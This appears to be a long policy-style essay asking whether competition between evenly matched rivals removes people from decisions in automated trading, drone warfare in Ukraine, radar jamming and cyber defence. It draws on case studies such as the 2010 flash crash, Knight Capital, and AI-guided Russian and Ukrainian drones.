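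Competition can change what automated systems do as well as how fast they do it. Breckenfelder (2020), in *How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?*, studied a 2009 reform in Stockholm that reduced the smallest amount by which many share prices could move. The change attracted new high-frequency traders to some shares. In those shares, speculation rose from about 29 to 41 per cent of high-frequency trading, and trading costs increased. In other shares, existing high-frequency traders became more active but no new ones arrived, and trading conditions stayed the same or improved.

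This is good evidence that extra competitors, rather than extra automated trading, made the software more aggressive. It is weak evidence about the effect of parity, because the reform changed how many firms competed in a share, not how evenly matched they were. The firms could also have their software snipe at rivals' stale prices more often without giving it any new permission.

### Where the people went

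People still decide a great deal in an automated market, but mostly before or after the trade. A trader might tell software to buy up to a million shares and never pay more than a certain price. For each individual order the human is out of the loop, while for the whole strategy the human is on the loop. Firms and exchanges use several kinds of control:

| Control | When it acts | What people do |
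|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders and losses | Before an order reaches the exchange | Choose the limits |
| Monitoring | While the software trades | Watch for unusual activity |
| Kill switch, which stops a firm's orders at once | When something goes wrong | Press it, or choose what triggers it |
| Circuit breaker, which halts or slows a market | When prices move too far | Choose the threshold, then use the pause to think |
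| Cancelling trades | Afterwards | Decide which trades to undo |

Rivalry over speed was only one reason for this change. Aquilina and colleagues note that electronic markets clearly reduced the cost of trading. A firm might have replaced floor traders to save money even without a close rival. Once one firm's computer could respond in a tenth of a second, competitors that relied on people would lose to it whether or not their own computers were any good.

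### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 1,000 points within 20 minutes, then recovered most of the loss. In their joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the American regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) traced the collapse to one large sale on a day when markets were already falling.

An investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, though it could have hired a broker to manage the sale or had its own staff enter the orders. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The firm gave this software a great deal of freedom, but it was selling a large holding, not racing anyone for a stale price, so its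 decision is poor evidence that rivals push each other into automation.

High-frequency traders first bought the contracts, then sold them, and soon were passing them back and forth among themselves because there were too few long-term buyers. This raised the trading volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell 900 in the next. If traders passing contracts to each other raised that volume to 30,000, it would aim to sell 2,700, even though no more people wanted to own them.

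By 2:45 p.m., the futures had fallen 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped futures trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buying interest grew and prices stabilised. CME Group, the exchange's owner, pointed out that the stock market had no such safeguard and kept falling. CME had an interest in praising its own system, but the timing supports its account.

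The five-second pause was too short for anyone to study what had gone wrong, so it probably helped by interrupting the automatic reactions and letting new orders collect. Other firms had set their software to stop when prices moved too far, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before trading resumed. These stops gave people more control over their firms' trading, but removed buyers just when the market needed them.

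In a survey that June, more than 80 per cent of American financial advisers who dealt with ordinary investors named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main cause of that day's turbulence. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures exchange's records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. They may still have made it worse. Trading habits that are harmless on a normal day can be dangerous in a falling market, so checking each firm's software separately might not have revealed the danger.

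### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million while its staff watched. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on August 1, 2012. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers.

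The mistake switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code used a setting that had once activated Power Peg, and on the eighth server it still did. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for a customer. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, and it had not tested Power Peg again, so the server kept sending orders.

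Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Then the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on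 those as well.

People were on the loop throughout, watching the system and able to disconnect it. But they did not know what was wrong, and Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. An automatic limit could have acted sooner without anyone understanding the fault. The SEC also concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. That check would have happened days before the market opened, when an hour's delay would have done Knight almost no harm.

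The SEC blamed Knight's mistake on missing procedures, not on a race with an equally capable rival, and a careless firm could make the same mistake without such a race. Knight may still have hurried the work, because regulators approved the new programme on July 3, less than a month before it began, and Knight wanted its customers to be able to use it from the start.

### Rules that accept automated trading

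Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or are obviously wrong. They must also review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. In its own assessment, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the software that sent out the orders failed.

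Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was far larger and probably gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty did.

The flash crash led to new controls on the markets. Within two weeks, the chair of the SEC told Congress that exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for any stock in the S&P 500 whose price moved too sharply. They later extended the pauses to other stocks. In 2013, exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, which stop a stock from trading too far from its recent price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The SEC made the bands permanent in 2019. An advisory committee also re-examined the five-second futures pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee thought the pause had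 worked but might be too short in future.

Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) traces the duties of algorithmic traders to Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, and the detailed standards under it. Since 2018, those standards have required firms to have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders. Neither the standards nor the American rule requires a person to approve each trade.

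National regulators in the EU have applied the law differently. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, set out what it expects of them in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing covers order limits, testing, management and the use of outside suppliers, and includes some guidance on AI because traders were using more of it. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is not binding, but advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

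According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer decides even one detail of an order, whether or not humans also intervene. Software that only chooses where to send an order, or handles it after the trade, does not count. A firm therefore can't escape the controls, including automatic limits, by having an employee click "approve" on orders whose price or timing a computer has chosen.

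### Making speed worth less

Limits and kill switches leave the race itself alone. Exchanges can also change their own rules so that being slightly faster earns less.

A speed bump is a deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX uses this time to update the prices of certain orders on its own system before anybody can trade against them. Delaying every message equally would not help by itself, since the messages would still arrive in the same order. Some other proposals would delay only the firms trying to buy or sell at posted prices, not the market makers trying to cancel their orders.

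In the earlier example, such a delay would let the market maker withdraw its $100.01 offer before the three buyers reached it, even if its computer was a little slower than theirs. But the market maker could also withdraw the offer when an ordinary investor was about to accept it. Several exchanges have proposed speed bumps, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators about what to do.

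Budish, Cramton and Shim favour frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for perhaps 100 milliseconds and then match them all at a single price, instead of processing them one by one. A firm with a two-millisecond lead would benefit only if news arrived in the last two milliseconds of an interval, or about 2 per cent of the time. With a lead of 10 microseconds, the chance would be one in 10,000.

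The auction would also make firms compete on price instead of speed. If the market maker failed to cancel in time, the three buyers would have to outbid one another, so the price would rise towards $100.05 and the $40 prize would almost disappear. In their letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also argued that batching would make small flash crashes less likely.

Aquilina and colleagues calculated what investors could save if such a design ended latency arbitrage. The races cost the equivalent of about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) on trades outside them. Investors were paying a little over 3 basis points to trade, so ending the races would reduce that cost by about 17 per cent. This figure was estimated from a market that still had races, not measured in a trial. Measurements from the rainy days point the same way, but rain made firms more equal in speed without making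 speed less valuable.

Some powerful firms would lose from these changes. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the winners of the speed race have a strong incentive to keep the present system. Exchanges also earn money from it, because trading firms pay them high fees to put computers in the same buildings as the exchanges' own.

Even a successful reform would not bring people back into trading decisions. An interval of 100 milliseconds is about half the time a person needs to press a button. Breckenfelder suggests one-second auctions as an example, which would give a trader time to notice a price but hardly enough to assess it, especially across hundreds of shares. Computers would keep making the trades because they are cheaper and can follow more prices at once. Likewise, an army that had made itself less vulnerable to delay would still have to choose to keep its officers involved in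 its decisions.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Traders must go through an exchange, which can impose the same delay on all of them. Opposing armies have no such intermediary. Even in finance, this advantage depends on trading venues working together. In 2010 the futures exchange stopped trading while the stock exchanges carried on, and American shares now trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues.

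Exchanges can also sometimes undo the damage. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most of Knight's mistaken trades stood, but its losses were financial and fell mainly on the firm itself. When an automatic weapon shoots down the wrong aircraft, the damage cannot be undone.

Trading software is also tested in real use far more often than a weapon is. When a London share has a race every minute, its traders get hundreds of results a day from which they can learn whether their software works. An air-defence crew may go years without facing a real attack.

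The London study would be almost impossible to repeat for two hostile armies, because no outside body can make them hand over the records of their weapons. For the London study, the British financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message from the exchange, including those from firms that lost a race, and a single clock had timed them all.

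## Whether jamming or rivalry made drones more autonomous

Researchers who study drones in Ukraine lack records like the London exchange's, so they work from wreckage, interviews with soldiers and manufacturers' claims. The war is still the closest thing to a combat test, because two armies have spent years using similar drones against each other.

Jamming by a rival is in one sense a form of competition, but even an army with poor AI can jam. If jamming explains most of the drone autonomy in Ukraine, parity between AI systems may have had little to do with it.

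### How jamming cuts the link

In electronic warfare, each side tries to find, block or fake the other's radio signals and to protect its own. Much of it in Ukraine concerns the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot watches live video from its camera and steers it by radio. Larger drones often navigate by GPS as well.

A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can no longer pick out its pilot's commands. Spoofing sends the drone false signals, such as a fake GPS position that leads it off course.

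A jammer near the target has an advantage over a distant pilot because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres from it, the jammer is 40 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone 1,600 times as strong as the pilot's commands.

Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, describes Russian jammers. Portable ones protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones with their own generators disrupt much wider areas. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

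### What terminal guidance does

Terminal guidance takes over for the stretch where the link is most likely to fail. An attack with the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, goes like this:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area by radio, while the screen shows how bad the interference is.
2. If the drone meets jamming on the way, the pilot can set it to hold its height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
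3. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks on to it.
4. Software steers the drone into the target. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections.

A drone flying at 25 metres a second crosses the last 250 metres in ten seconds, so the software doesn't have to fly alone for long, but it has to lock on to the target before the jamming starts. According to CSIS, the distance at which Ukrainian software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. The earlier range left the pilot almost no margin for locking on before the jamming.

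The software would be useful even without jamming, because pilots also face a signal delay of two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

### Following a target and choosing one

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, so the software doesn't need to identify it. Bondar describes a simple version on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. After the operator marks an object, the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without determining whether it is a tank or a tractor.

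A drone that chooses its own target needs software that recognises kinds of object and permission to attack one that nobody has marked. Many systems have the software but not the permission, so the software finds possible targets and a pilot picks one. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by Martyshchenko, in *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), said that a pilot may not see a target that the AI has spotted from a kilometre away and marked with a square. A pilot who approves a target he can't make out is only deciding whether to trust the software.

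### How much difference the software makes

The best-known drone hit rates come from interviews, not trials. Soldiers and companies told CSIS that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although the increase calculated from its figures could be anywhere from 3.5 to eight times.

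These figures probably overstate how much the software helps. Very skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so their gain may be closer to double. Units may also save their guided drones for tanks and other large targets, against which the software works best. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law claims that its TFL-1 guidance module makes a drone four times more likely to hit, according to Defense One (2026), but the company has an interest in reporting a high number.

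The figures also don't separate the effect of jamming from those of pilot error, signal delay or hills, so they can't show how much of the gain an army would lose if its enemy stopped jamming.

The savings alone could persuade an army to buy the software. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module cost $50 to $100. Suppose a plain drone costs $500 and the module adds $100. If 15 per cent of plain drones hit their targets, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. If 75 per cent of drones with the module do, each hit costs $800. A commander would want that saving whether or not the enemy was evenly matched.

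#### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* quotes a 2025 report by the Institute for the Study of War, which found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

Russia had made simple guidance standard on at least one cheap drone model. Bondar reports that every mass-produced Molniya has basic AI functions by default, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. But by 2026 Russia was launching 10,000 FPVs a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. At the September 2025 rate, Molniya-2 launches would equal less than 1 per cent of that total, though some of the FPVs may also have had guidance software.

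Ukraine's use of autonomous drones grew quickly in 2026. By July, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) was describing heavy strikes by autonomous attack drones on Russian supply lines. One model, the Hornet, costs less than $10,000 to produce, according to CFR's *How Ukraine's drone innovation reversed Russia's momentum*. The clearest figure for the autonomous share of all drones is still from 2024 and is certainly out of date.

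### When software chose the target

The V2U is the Russian drone that Bondar considers probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists found modems for mobile-phone networks in the V2Us they intercepted in June and July 2025, but none in those they intercepted in October and November. Without a modem, an operator had no apparent way to approve a target after launch.

Bondar also cites a reported incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She takes this as a sign that the group chose its own targets. But specialists who opened V2Us a month later found that they still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

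The evidence is better for a strike on July 6, 2026, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, investigators found that operators sent a Molniya drone towards a petrol station and that software on board then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them.

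The wreckage from this and similar attacks had no radio antenna. That alone is weak evidence of autonomy, because an old-fashioned autopilot can fly to fixed coordinates without one. But the drones also carried a small Nvidia computer whose contents Russia had not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the code listing which objects to attack.

Russia has not acknowledged the strike, and the account depends on Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the same New York Times report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Even so, readable code is much stronger evidence that a machine made the choice than anyone had for the Kargu-2 in Libya.

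People still chose the area and trained the software to look for certain objects, but the software chose which one to hit. The same is true of the Harpy, so the Pentagon would call this Molniya autonomous too.

*Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine had also tested self-targeting systems in Crimea, with no civilian casualties. The contrast between Russia, which removed its operators, and Ukraine, which kept them, was therefore weaker by the summer of 2026 than it had been a year earlier. But these were tests, not routine use, and in October *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) still reported President Zelenskyy's warning that AI-led battlefield decisions could come the next year.

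Manufacturers sometimes claim more than this. ZALA, which makes Russia's Lancet drone, has credited it with hitting fast naval drones, and reports on the Lancet's upgraded software suggest that AI is decisive in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the flight path in a video of one such strike looked as if a person had steered the drone to the end.

### Ways to keep the pilot

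If jamming forced armies to remove people, they must have had no workable way to keep the pilot connected. In fact they had several.

With frequency hopping, the drone and the pilot's transmitter switch channels together in a pattern the enemy doesn't know. A jammer that can't follow the pattern has to spread its power across all the channels. A relay drone carries a radio nearer the target and passes on the pilot's commands, so they arrive stronger and get round hills. A fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link, carrying commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. It unwinds from a spool on the drone as the drone flies.

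The earlier example, with the pilot 10 kilometres away and the jammer at 250 metres, shows how far each of these helps:

| Link to the drone | Jamming compared with the pilot's signal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio | 1,600 times as strong | Fails near the target |
| Hopping over 100 channels | 16 times as strong | A better radio |
| Relay drone 1 km away | 16 times as strong | Another drone in the right place |
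| Hopping and relay | 0.16 times as strong | Both of the above |
| Fibre-optic cable | No radio signal to jam | Weight, range and cable |

The table is based on transmitters of equal power. A jammer ten times as strong would defeat even hopping and relay combined. Radio remedies are therefore unreliable close to a well-defended target, but they can work well for an aircraft that stays farther away.

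American companies' drones had mixed results against jamming. Russian jamming defeated Skydio's X2, which used fixed frequencies, in 2022. Two years later Shield AI sent Ukraine its V-BAT reconnaissance drone, which at first relied on frequency hopping and stronger links rather than full autonomy. Shield AI told CSIS that a V-BAT with added navigation software later flew through a test with seven jammers, then found a Russian missile battery for Ukrainian rockets to hit.

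#### What the cable costs

Russia began using fibre-optic FPV drones in 2023, according to 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber optic cable* (2026), and Ukraine soon copied them. The Atlantic Council says the Russian drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before its withdrawal in March 2025. An analyst quoted by Euromaidan Press said that by 2026, 60 per cent of Russia's FPVs in certain key sectors used a cable. In those sectors, Russia's main defence against jamming kept a person steering the drone all the way to the target.

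The cable adds weight and cost. UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped* lists ranges from 5 kilometres to between 40 and 50, but a longer cable needs a bigger, heavier reel. The Kyiv Independent notes that the spool requires a larger drone. The added weight also leaves less capacity for explosives. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, expected one Russian drone to have a shorter range and a smaller warhead if its makers added a cable. He thought it could still strike up to 20 kilometres away. Cable also became more expensive, which made the method much less cost-effective in 2026.

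Terminal guidance avoids most of these drawbacks. In Bondar's judgment, it let the Molniya keep its range, explosives and battery life while resisting jamming about as well as a cable would. The Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 kilometres, farther than any of the recorded cables reach.

A shortage of trained pilots also favours autonomy, even where a fibre-optic cable would defeat jamming. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv told ISW that Russian units there still mostly used radio-controlled FPVs because they lacked trained operators for the fibre-optic ones. Fibre-optic drones still need a skilled pilot, while soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

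#### Whether jamming forced the choice

Jamming is a good explanation for why software took over the last seconds of steering, but a much weaker one for why software began to choose targets. People can choose a fixed target before launch, when there is no link to jam, and leave only the flying to the software.

Ukraine's Lyutyi drone shows that people can keep much of the control over a drone even at very long range. It attacks oil refineries more than 1,250 kilometres away, after crossing a 60-kilometre belt of jammers near the border. One operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan covering the target and each minute of the mission. Software flies parts of the route, but a person mainly handles the final approach. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the link between operator and drone works at that distance, and other armies may not be able to copy it.

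Jamming alone does not easily explain why Russia let the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike choose its target. The city is about 14 kilometres from the front, well within range of drones controlled through the longer cables, although these would have carried less explosive. Petrol stations do not move, so planners could also have marked a particular tank in advance. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thought the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them. If he is right, Russia let the drone choose its target in order to develop the technology, perhaps for later use against moving vehicles, which planners cannot mark in advance.

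That would still make the strike a product of rivalry in the broad sense that Russia wanted better weapons to use against Ukraine, but it isn't evidence that Russia acted because the two sides' AI was equally good. The Ukrainians interviewed for CSIS also named pressure from the enemy as one influence on their own drones, along with the market, geopolitics and Chinese export bans on key parts.

### Measure and countermeasure

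Each side's answer to jamming has given the other a new problem:

| Date | Change | Effect on people's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Russia jams drones with fixed frequencies | Pilots lose the link |
| 2023 | Russia introduces fibre-optic FPVs | Pilots keep control |
| 2024 | Ukraine starts buying AI-enhanced drones | Software steers at the end |
| October–November 2025 | V2Us appear without modems | Operators can't approve targets in flight |
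| February 2026 | Starlink cuts off Russia's smuggled terminals | Russian operators lose satellite links |
| May 2026 | Russia begins testing AI-guided Molniyas | Software chooses some targets |

The last two rows suggest that losing a communications link pushes an army towards letting drones choose their own targets. One version of the Molniya had reportedly used Starlink, the American satellite internet service, and the tests began about three months after that access was cut off. But Russia had spent several months testing self-targeting on the V2U before the cut-off, so the cut-off can't have started the programme, though it may have sped it up.

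Defenders are now adapting to AI guidance. In October 2026, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped") discussed why jamming may be losing its effect and what dummy targets can do against AI-guided drones. CSIS had found that AI could sometimes recognize decoys that fool a person, but that developers had to keep retraining it on new battlefield images. Decoys are especially useful against a drone with no link to an operator, because nobody can call it off after noticing that the target is fake.

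#### Whether the sides were level

This cycle is good evidence that competition drives change. Either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, according to CSIS, and if an army stopped adapting, its drones would soon be useless. It is much harder to tell whether being evenly matched sped up the changes.

Russia and Ukraine were seldom evenly matched in every respect. Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, conceded in August 2025 that Russia led in both the number and the range of fibre-optic drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) found that Ukraine still trailed in January. CSIS had judged, however, that Ukraine led in guidance software, partly because its developers encrypted it. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes a similar split,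 in which Russia is slower to innovate but produces proven designs in greater numbers.

Russia removed the V2U's modem when it was ahead in cable-guided drones and probably behind in software. It began testing the AI-guided Molniya in a year when, according to Defense One, several long-term trends were moving in Ukraine's favour. Ukraine's AI drones spread over the same months, when Ukraine seemed to be gaining. Both sides made these changes, during both Russian and Ukrainian leads, and the changes don't cluster around any moment when the two armies were clearly equal.

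Battlefield success is also a poor measure of whose drones are better. An analyst featured in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credited Ukraine's improvement more to how it combined drones with infantry and artillery than to the drones themselves.

An army that is weak in one answer to jamming may turn to another, whether or not its AI is as good as its enemy's. This pattern fits the evidence at least as well as parity does. Ukraine relied more on software after lagging in cables, and Russia tested drones that didn't need satellite links after losing access to them. But two cases are too few to establish the pattern, and Russia's work on the V2U doesn't fit it neatly, because Russia had plenty of cables at the time.

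### Software that chooses how to jam

People have handed more decisions to machines in jamming than in steering drones. To avoid a missile, an aircraft has to interfere with the radar tracking it. The radar sends out pulses and times their echoes, and the aircraft's jammer can drown those echoes in noise or send back false ones that make the aircraft appear to be somewhere else.

Older jammers match each signal against a library of known radars and use the response engineers have stored for it. This fails when the enemy uses a radar that isn't in the library. Modern radars can change their signals through software, and analysts may need weeks or months to study a new signal and write a response. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures to let an aircraft's own equipment work out a response in flight.

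Such software measures the unfamiliar signal's frequency and the length and spacing of its pulses. From these it estimates what the radar is doing, such as searching the sky or tracking one aircraft. It then tries a response and checks how the radar's behaviour changes. If a radar that was tracking the aircraft goes back to searching, the response has probably worked, and the software will favour it next time. If not, it tries a different response.

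No person could approve each jamming attempt. If a radar sends 1,000 pulses a second and changes frequency with every pulse, someone who takes 200 milliseconds to press a button would be 200 pulses late. Instead, people decide beforehand when the aircraft may jam and which frequencies it must leave alone. They supervise the mission from on the loop but are out of the loop for each response, much like traders who set limits for their software.

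The software can still learn the wrong response. An enemy might make its radar appear to lose the aircraft while a second sensor keeps tracking it, so the jammer would keep repeating a response that doesn't work. Armies also have few chances to practise against an enemy's secret wartime signals, and they publish little evidence of how well these systems work.

The need for speed did remove people from individual decisions here, but that need came from how fast the enemy's radar changes, not from how closely the two sides' AI is matched. A weak country that bought one modern radar would create the same problem.

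Rules on human control barely apply to jamming, because jamming a radar doesn't strike anyone directly. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment don't need the senior review that other autonomous weapons do. Jamming can still have serious indirect effects. A drone that loses its link may crash where its pilot didn't intend, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, told CSIS that his own side's jamming often interfered with Ukrainian drones.

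## How far cyber defenders have handed decisions to machines

Network defenders already let software make decisions that an army might leave to an officer, such as when to cut off a suspected intruder. Few rules prevent this, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities. Attackers and defenders can often use the same AI models. Cyber defence should therefore be a good place to see whether evenly matched opponents push each other to remove people from decisions.

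### How long each side takes

Most figures on the speed of attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives figures from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers figures from Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services. A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief relies on a third set, from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that a group of security researchers maintains.

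| Interval | Length | Period | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a break-in to handing access to a second criminal group | 22 seconds (median) | 2025 | Mandiant |
| From a criminal break-in to spreading beyond the first machine | 48 minutes (average) | 2024 | CrowdStrike, a security vendor |
| From a flaw's disclosure to its first observed use | Under a day (average) | 2026 | Zero Day Clock |
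| From the release of a fix to the flaw's first use | −7 days (average) | 2025 | Mandiant |
| From detecting a flaw to fixing it completely | 43 days (median) | 2026 report | Verizon |

Some of the speed-up in the table has little to do with AI. The hand-off between criminal groups took more than eight hours in 2022 and now takes seconds because the first group, through better planning, often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Even so, an analyst who needs two minutes to approve cutting off a machine will usually be too late to prevent the hand-off.

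The average of −7 days in the fourth row means that attackers used a flaw, on average, a week before a fix for it existed. Averages like this can mislead because one extreme case can shift them a lot. If attackers used nine flaws ten days after the fix came out and a tenth flaw 160 days before, the average would also be −7 days. Faster approval would help with the nine but not with the tenth, which attackers used before there was a fix to install.

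Verizon's 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, can include finding the affected machines, testing the fix and waiting until a system can go offline. Removing a manager's approval might save only a small part of that time. Over the same period, the share of flaws known to be used by attackers that organisations fixed completely fell from 38 to 26 per cent. Help Net Security points out that these data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI can't explain these changes. Mandiant likewise did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blamed most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures.

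The US government has responded by shortening its deadlines for fixing flaws. According to the software company Automox, federal civilian agencies used to have 15 days for flaws in internet-facing systems and about two weeks for flaws attackers were already using. In June 2026 CISA, the US cyber security agency, cut the deadline to three days for the most dangerous flaws, partly because AI may help attackers move faster. Security Boulevard's *CISA to Require Federal Agencies to Patch Some Vulnerabilities Within 3 Days* (2026) lists the four criteria for judging a flaw: whether the system is on the public internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them.

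This order requires agencies to act quickly but doesn't give software any new permission. Still, an agency that can't test a fix within three days has a new reason to let software install it untested.

### Which decisions software makes

Practice varies, but large organisations usually divide the main defensive decisions roughly like this:

| Decision | Who decides in 2026 | Cost of an error | Can people undo it? |
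|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Software | Wasted attention, or a missed attack | Yes, by dismissing it |
| Isolate a machine | Software for ordinary computers, people for vital servers | An employee's lost hour, or a stopped production line | Yes, usually within minutes |
| Disable an account | Software in clear cases, people for senior administrators | Someone locked out of their work | Yes, usually within minutes |
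| Change a firewall | Software for single requests, people for broad rules | Lost customers, or an office cut off | Yes, almost at once |
| Install a fix | Software on phones and browsers, people on vital servers | Crashed systems or damaged data | Sometimes, and often slowly |

Software has to raise the alerts because nobody could read all of a large network's traffic. It now also makes some of the decisions about whether an attack is real and how to respond. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can cut off a machine or disable an account on its own when it detects an attack with high confidence, and an analyst can reverse either step. People mostly write or buy firewall rules, and software applies them to each request.

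Organisations are most cautious about fixes for important systems, because other programs may rely on the behaviour a fix changes. A fix can also be difficult to undo if the new version has already converted the organisation's data to a new format.

Whether to act on an alarm at once or wait for a person depends heavily on how much damage a mistaken response would do. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is genuine, *L* the extra damage from waiting if it is, and *C* the damage from acting if it is false. Acting at once causes (1 − *q*)*C* of damage on average, and waiting causes *qL*, so acting at once is better when *q* is above *C*/(*C* + *L*).

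Suppose that wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $500 and that waiting during a real attack costs $50,000. Software should then isolate the laptop whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 per cent. For a hospital's records server, both costs might be $200,000, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. With costs like these, which are invented, an organisation could sensibly let software decide about the laptop and leave the server to its staff, even when the attacker is the same.

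Defenders let software raise every alert but seldom let it install fixes on vital servers by itself. How much harm an error would do, and how easily people could undo it, explains this difference much better than how evenly matched the opponents are. The attacker is equally capable whichever decision the defender is making, so an even match can't explain why defenders delegate one decision and not the other.

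A more capable attacker could still shift these decisions over time by raising *L*. If *L* rises tenfold, the laptop's threshold falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which changes little because software was already isolating laptops. The server's threshold falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, which might well persuade the hospital to let software decide. But *L* depends on how much damage the attacker can do, and an attacker far better than the defender would raise it at least as much as an evenly matched one would.

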